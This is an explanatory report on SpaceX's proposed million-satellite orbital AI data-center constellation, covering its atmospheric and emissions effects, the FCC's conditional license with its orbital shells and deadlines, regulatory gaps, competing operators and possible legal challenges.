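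In 2023, scientists led by Daniel Murphy of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported finding aluminum and other spacecraft metals in about 10 percent of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. The harm to ozone, by contrast, is a prediction from chemistry and computer models, and the models' results differ. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes a NOAA simulation in which the particles gathered between 10 and 30 kilometers up, away from the tropics, and led to "a weaker springtime ozone hole". Taken literally, that means less ozone loss over Antarctica.

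That simulation assumed 10,000 tons a year. If this is the mass of the satellites, according to the paper describing the simulation, Starmind's annual total would be about 34 to 43 times as large at AI1's published mass. If it is the mass of the aluminum oxide, Starmind's total would be four or five times as large. In both cases, the simulated effects may not increase in proportion to the mass.

SpaceX plans to start with far fewer satellites, watch for effects and adjust before it expands. It also wants to time some reentries so that scientists can observe them. This approach is sensible but may miss slow effects. Ferreira and colleagues estimate that the particles could take up to 30 years to sink to the ozone layer, by which time SpaceX would have replaced the whole constellation several times.

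### What launches add

Ohs and colleagues put Starship's fuel at 1,030 tons of methane per flight. Burning it completely produces about 2,800 tons of carbon dioxide and 2,300 tons of water vapor.

Based on AI1's published mass and 100 tons per flight, maintaining Starmind would take 3,400 to 4,300 flights a year, which would release about 8 to 10 million tons of water vapor. Much of it would enter the lower atmosphere, where it makes little difference. But the stratosphere is very dry, and water vapor there can remain for years, trap heat and affect ozone.

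Soot also lasts much longer in the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and it absorbs sunlight. Starship burns methane, which is cleaner than the kerosene in Falcon 9, so it should make less soot per ton of fuel. But thousands of flights a year by a much larger rocket could still add a lot of soot.

### Compared with data centers on the ground

SpaceX calls orbital data centers the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI, but its March filing gives no figures for the emissions, water or land they would save. Published estimates conflict on whether they would reduce carbon emissions.

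*Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) compares the emissions from one 10-kilowatt Nvidia computer in orbit and on Earth over five years. If launched on Starship, the computer would cause emissions equivalent to 108 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 15 tons on the ground. The study counts launch fuel, rocket manufacturing, nitrogen oxides from reentry and part of the computer's manufacturing, but not aluminum oxide. It covers one satellite's lifetime, but a replacement would repeat both the emissions and the computing, so the ratio would stay the same.

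Several of the comparison's assumptions make orbit look worse. The computer on Earth runs on its own solar panels and batteries, which few real data centers do. In the model, all electricity passes through a battery, but a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs one for only a small part of the year. The study also assumes 135 kilograms of emissions per kilogram launched on Starship, about four times the 34 kilograms that Ohs and colleagues calculate.

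Bargatin and colleagues reach the opposite result by comparing orbit with gas power. They estimate that a gas-powered data center on the ground would directly emit at least ten times as much carbon dioxide over five years as one in orbit. But they count only the carbon dioxide from the launch itself, and their satellite weighs 5 kilograms per kilowatt, less than a third of AI1's mass per kilowatt.

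A rough estimate for AI1 falls between the two. The table uses Ohs and colleagues' figures for launch, reentry, solar panels and batteries, and leaves out the computers and the rest of the satellite.

| Power supply | Emissions per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Gas on the ground, fuel only | 500 g |
| Orbit, satellite of 7.1 t | 65 g |
| Solar panels and batteries on the ground | 34 g |
| Orbit, AI1 at 2.1 t | 32 g |

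Orbital data centers appear to emit much less carbon than gas-powered ones on the ground, but no less than solar-powered ones. This estimate assumes that each Starship flies 20 times and carries 150 tons. It excludes soot, water vapor and aluminum oxide, which could matter more than the carbon dioxide.

How much land and water orbital data centers would save also depends on what would be built on the ground instead. Solar farms would need about 90 square kilometers per gigawatt of computing, or almost 11,000 square kilometers for 120 gigawatts, about the area of Jamaica. Gas plants would need far less. Orbital data centers would use no cooling water, but data centers on the ground can already avoid using most of it with sealed systems.

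## The US license for SpaceX's constellation

On November 25, 2026, the FCC authorized SpaceX to operate up to one million Starmind satellites. It did not consider their effects on the night sky or the atmosphere, because it regards those as outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX can't yet operate the full million, because four of the six orbital shells in the license are still off limits.

### From application to license

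SpaceX applied on January 30, and the FCC opened the application to public comment five days later with *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX described the constellation as a first step toward a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star. It asked to operate the satellites at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometers, in shells up to 50 kilometers thick.

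SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and its requirement for a surety bond, which is money an operator forfeits if it fails to build its system. The bond for a constellation is at most $5 million, so waiving it would matter little to a company of SpaceX's size. SpaceX also asked to skip the usual processing round, in which companies that want the same frequencies apply together and then share them.

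Opponents had until March 6 to file objections, and SpaceX answered them on March 16. The FCC let all sides keep submitting arguments as long as they disclosed them. The environmental group CSE was still replying to a later SpaceX submission on September 22, in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication* (2026).

The FCC's Space Bureau, which licenses satellites, issued its decision less than ten months after SpaceX applied. Boucher notes that the order, DA 26-1273, is only 14 pages long. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) gives the formal result as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part — with conditions". Musk said Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world", according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* (2026).

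### What the opponents wanted

The order names Amazon's satellite subsidiary, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society as opponents. Several environmental groups also objected. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In March, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed a comment on whether NEPA applied to Starmind (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026, *Comment*). Bear was once deputy general counsel of the White House council that oversees the law.

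In July, PEER joined Earthjustice, DarkSky International and Environment America in challenging the plans of SpaceX and its competitors, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Environmental politics could reshape the future of orbital data centers*. The groups wanted a federal review before any approval, according to Hiar (2026) in *Billionaires want data centers in space*.

| Who | What they raised or asked for | Result |
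|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Viasat | Debris and collision risks | License granted, but no debris approval yet above 600 km |
| NASA | More detail about orbits and the deployment schedule | Six defined shells and four deadlines |
| American Astronomical Society | Protection for optical and infrared astronomy | Outside the FCC's jurisdiction |
| Environmental groups | A federal environmental review first | No review |
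| Secure World Foundation | A technical review that includes launches, reentries and the night sky | Debris review only |

The FCC made some concessions to opponents on debris but almost none on pollution or astronomy. The Secure World Foundation had recommended approving such constellations in phases. The FCC partly did this by setting phases based on altitude, but it authorized the full million satellites at once instead of starting with a smaller number and waiting to see how safely SpaceX operated them.

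### The six shells

The order permits six shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometers. The upper limit is about half the maximum altitude SpaceX first requested. Two shells lie entirely below 600 kilometers, and the other four start at 686 kilometers or higher, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two lower shells. Before SpaceX can deploy in the other four, it must apply to change its license and submit a final debris plan.

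The FCC normally requires a satellite in low Earth orbit to reenter within five years of finishing its mission. Above 600 kilometers, air drag alone would usually take longer than that to bring a satellite down, so the satellite needs working thrusters to meet the deadline.

The FCC deferred SpaceX's request to leave some of the higher satellites in disposal orbits around Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. Escaping Earth's gravity from an altitude of 1,000 kilometers takes a change in speed of about 3 kilometers per second, more than ten times what reentry takes. SpaceX would have to launch a lot of extra propellant with every satellite bound for solar orbit. It has a reason to consider this, since satellites that never reenter leave no metal in the atmosphere, but so far it is only a proposal.

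This deferral affects most of the constellation. In SpaceX's March example, all roughly 998,000 satellites were placed at 686 kilometers or higher, in four groups that appear to match the four upper shells. The orbits SpaceX listed in May would hold almost 1.2 million satellites. If the upper shells have not changed, the two lower ones have room for only about 200,000, and SpaceX will need a second approval to launch the rest.

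The FCC made a similar distinction in January 2026. FCC records show that it authorized 7,500 more Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. SatNews (2026) reported that the 14,988 deferred satellites were those meant for orbits above 600 kilometers.

### The radio license

Starmind will communicate mainly by laser, which the FCC does not license. The FCC gave SpaceX permission to use radio as a backup for checking a satellite's condition, tracking it and sending it commands. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives the frequencies as 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites.

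SpaceX had asked to use 18.3–19.3 gigahertz for transmissions to the ground and got half of that range. Satellites in geostationary orbit, including Viasat's, are the main users of the other half.

SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators in these bands and accept any interference they cause. If its signals cause documented harm, it must immediately stop transmitting until it fixes the problem. These terms are reasonable for a link that SpaceX expects to use rarely. But SpaceX would need the link most when a satellite's lasers had failed, and it would then be steering the satellite over a channel with no legal protection from interference.

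SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have reentered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. These reports will let outsiders check Musk's claim that orbit won't get crowded.

### The deadlines

The FCC set four deadlines, although SpaceX had asked for none. Deadlines keep companies from holding frequencies that others could use. The last column of the table assumes every satellite supplies its chips with 120 kilowatts, as AI1 would.

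| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 1 | 120 kW |
| November 25, 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| November 25, 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| November 25, 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

The schedule is more generous than the FCC rules in force when SpaceX applied. Those rules gave a constellation six years to put half its satellites into operation and nine years for all of them, so the deadlines would have been 2032 and 2035. The new dates follow the more relaxed schedule of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies between countries.

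The license's deadlines are also much later than Musk's forecasts. He expects the first launches in 2027 and says that in 2028 more computing will be added each month in orbit than on the ground. The FCC requires only one working satellite until November 2035. SpaceX could therefore miss his dates by several years without breaking the license's terms, so the license is not evidence of whether those dates are realistic.

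Even so, the later deadlines would be hard to meet. If each satellite lasts five years, every satellite working in November 2040 must have reached orbit after November 2035. From then on, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day, the same rate it would need to maintain the full constellation.

GeekRadar describes the deadlines as conditions for keeping the license, and a satellite counts only once it is working in its assigned orbit. SpaceX would probably not lose the whole license if it missed a deadline. In its 2022 license for second-generation Starlink satellites, the FCC warned that a missed deadline could reduce the authorization to the satellites already in use. Under the same terms, if SpaceX had 300,000 satellites in 2038, it could keep operating them but would need new permission to add more. It could also ask for more time.

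The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2028, the license would expire in 2043, so SpaceX would need to renew it within three years of completing the constellation on the FCC's schedule.

### What no agency decides

The FCC's authority over Starmind comes from the backup radio link. A constellation that used only lasers might not need an FCC license, although it would create as much debris and reflect as much sunlight. Mondaq's *Bringing order to orbit* says orbital data centers raise questions about how far the agency's authority extends beyond traditional communications satellites.

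Other agencies and treaties cover parts of the rest:

| Matter | Who has authority |
|---|---|
| Safety of Starship's launches and landings | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Radio interference between countries | ITU, through national governments |
| Debris plans of US commercial satellites | FCC, as part of the radio license |
| Damage to other countries' people or satellites | The launching state, under a 1972 treaty |
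| Brightness of satellites | Nobody |
| Pollution from satellites that burn up | Nobody |
| Total number of satellites in a shell | Nobody |

The FAA studies the environmental effects of launches, but it licenses reentry only for vehicles designed to land intact, so a satellite that burns up needs no FAA reentry license. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, does not control aluminum oxide.

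The American Astronomical Society says the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Leaving astronomy out is defensible if Congress gave the FCC power only over communications. But the FCC already regulates debris, which isn't a radio matter either, so treating astronomy differently is hard to justify on principle.

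Mondaq reports that a president has ordered the Commerce Department to evaluate ways of regulating new kinds of space activity, and that Congress has tried for nearly a decade to pass a broad law on commercial space. SpaceX's brightness target will remain voluntary until one of these efforts succeeds.

International law mostly applies after something goes wrong. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for authorizing and supervising its companies' activities in space. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the country that launched an object must pay for any damage it causes on the ground. For damage in orbit, the country pays only if it or the people it is responsible for were at fault. Fault is hard to prove when the fragment that caused the damage was too small to track.

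The best-known claim under the convention was for damage on the ground, after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. No treaty covers the cost of avoiding other satellites, so an operator that had to make thousands of extra maneuvers because of Starmind could not expect compensation.

### Competitors' filings

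The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. As of November 26, the FCC had approved only SpaceX's constellation and said it was still reviewing the others.

| Operator | Country | Satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | FCC decision pending, first test satellite launched in 2025 |
| Blue Origin | US | 51,600 | FCC decision pending |
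| Cowboy Space | US | 20,000 | FCC decision pending |
| Google and Planet | US | 81 | Research design, one prototype in orbit and two due in 2027 |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 | First 12 launched in May 2025 |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | Planned |

The Starmind decision gives the companies behind the three pending American plans good reason to expect approval, at least below 600 kilometers. But Blue Origin's plan extends to 1,800 kilometers and Cowboy Space's starts at 700, so both may face the same questions about disposal as SpaceX.

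Chinese operators don't need an FCC license unless they want to serve the United States. China files its plans with the ITU, and in December 2025 it notified the agency of two constellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites. It has not said that these would be data centers. Filing is cheap, and many constellations never get beyond that stage, so the number is a poor guide to what China will launch. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies but not orbital traffic, and it cannot tell Chinese and American operators to use different altitudes.

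### Attempts to overturn the license

Environmental groups criticized the FCC for approving Starmind without an environmental review, as Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) reported the next day. *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reported on December 7 that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision. No formal appeal was public by then.

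Opponents have until late December to ask the Space Bureau to reconsider the order or the full Commission to review it. They generally have to go to the full Commission before they can sue. In the summer, DarkSky asked the full Commission to overturn the bureau's approval of a satellite designed to reflect sunlight to the ground (FCC, *Order and Authorization*, 2026; SatNews, *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval*, 2026). A petition does not automatically suspend a license, so SpaceX could keep preparing to launch.

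The full Commission is unlikely to reverse the bureau, because its chairman, Brendan Carr, announced the approval and called it historic. Opponents would probably have to win in court, where the precedents favor the FCC. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected DarkSky's argument that the agency should have done an environmental assessment before approving 7,500 Starlink satellites. The next year the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how to carry out such reviews.

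Starmind is more than 130 times as large as the constellation in the 2024 case, so opponents have a stronger argument that its environmental effects are significant. The FCC's claim that it lacks jurisdiction may also be easier to challenge than a finding that the effects are small. Under another 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a court could decide for itself whether the FCC must consider the environment. Even if opponents won that point, the court might only order the FCC to study the effects and decide again.
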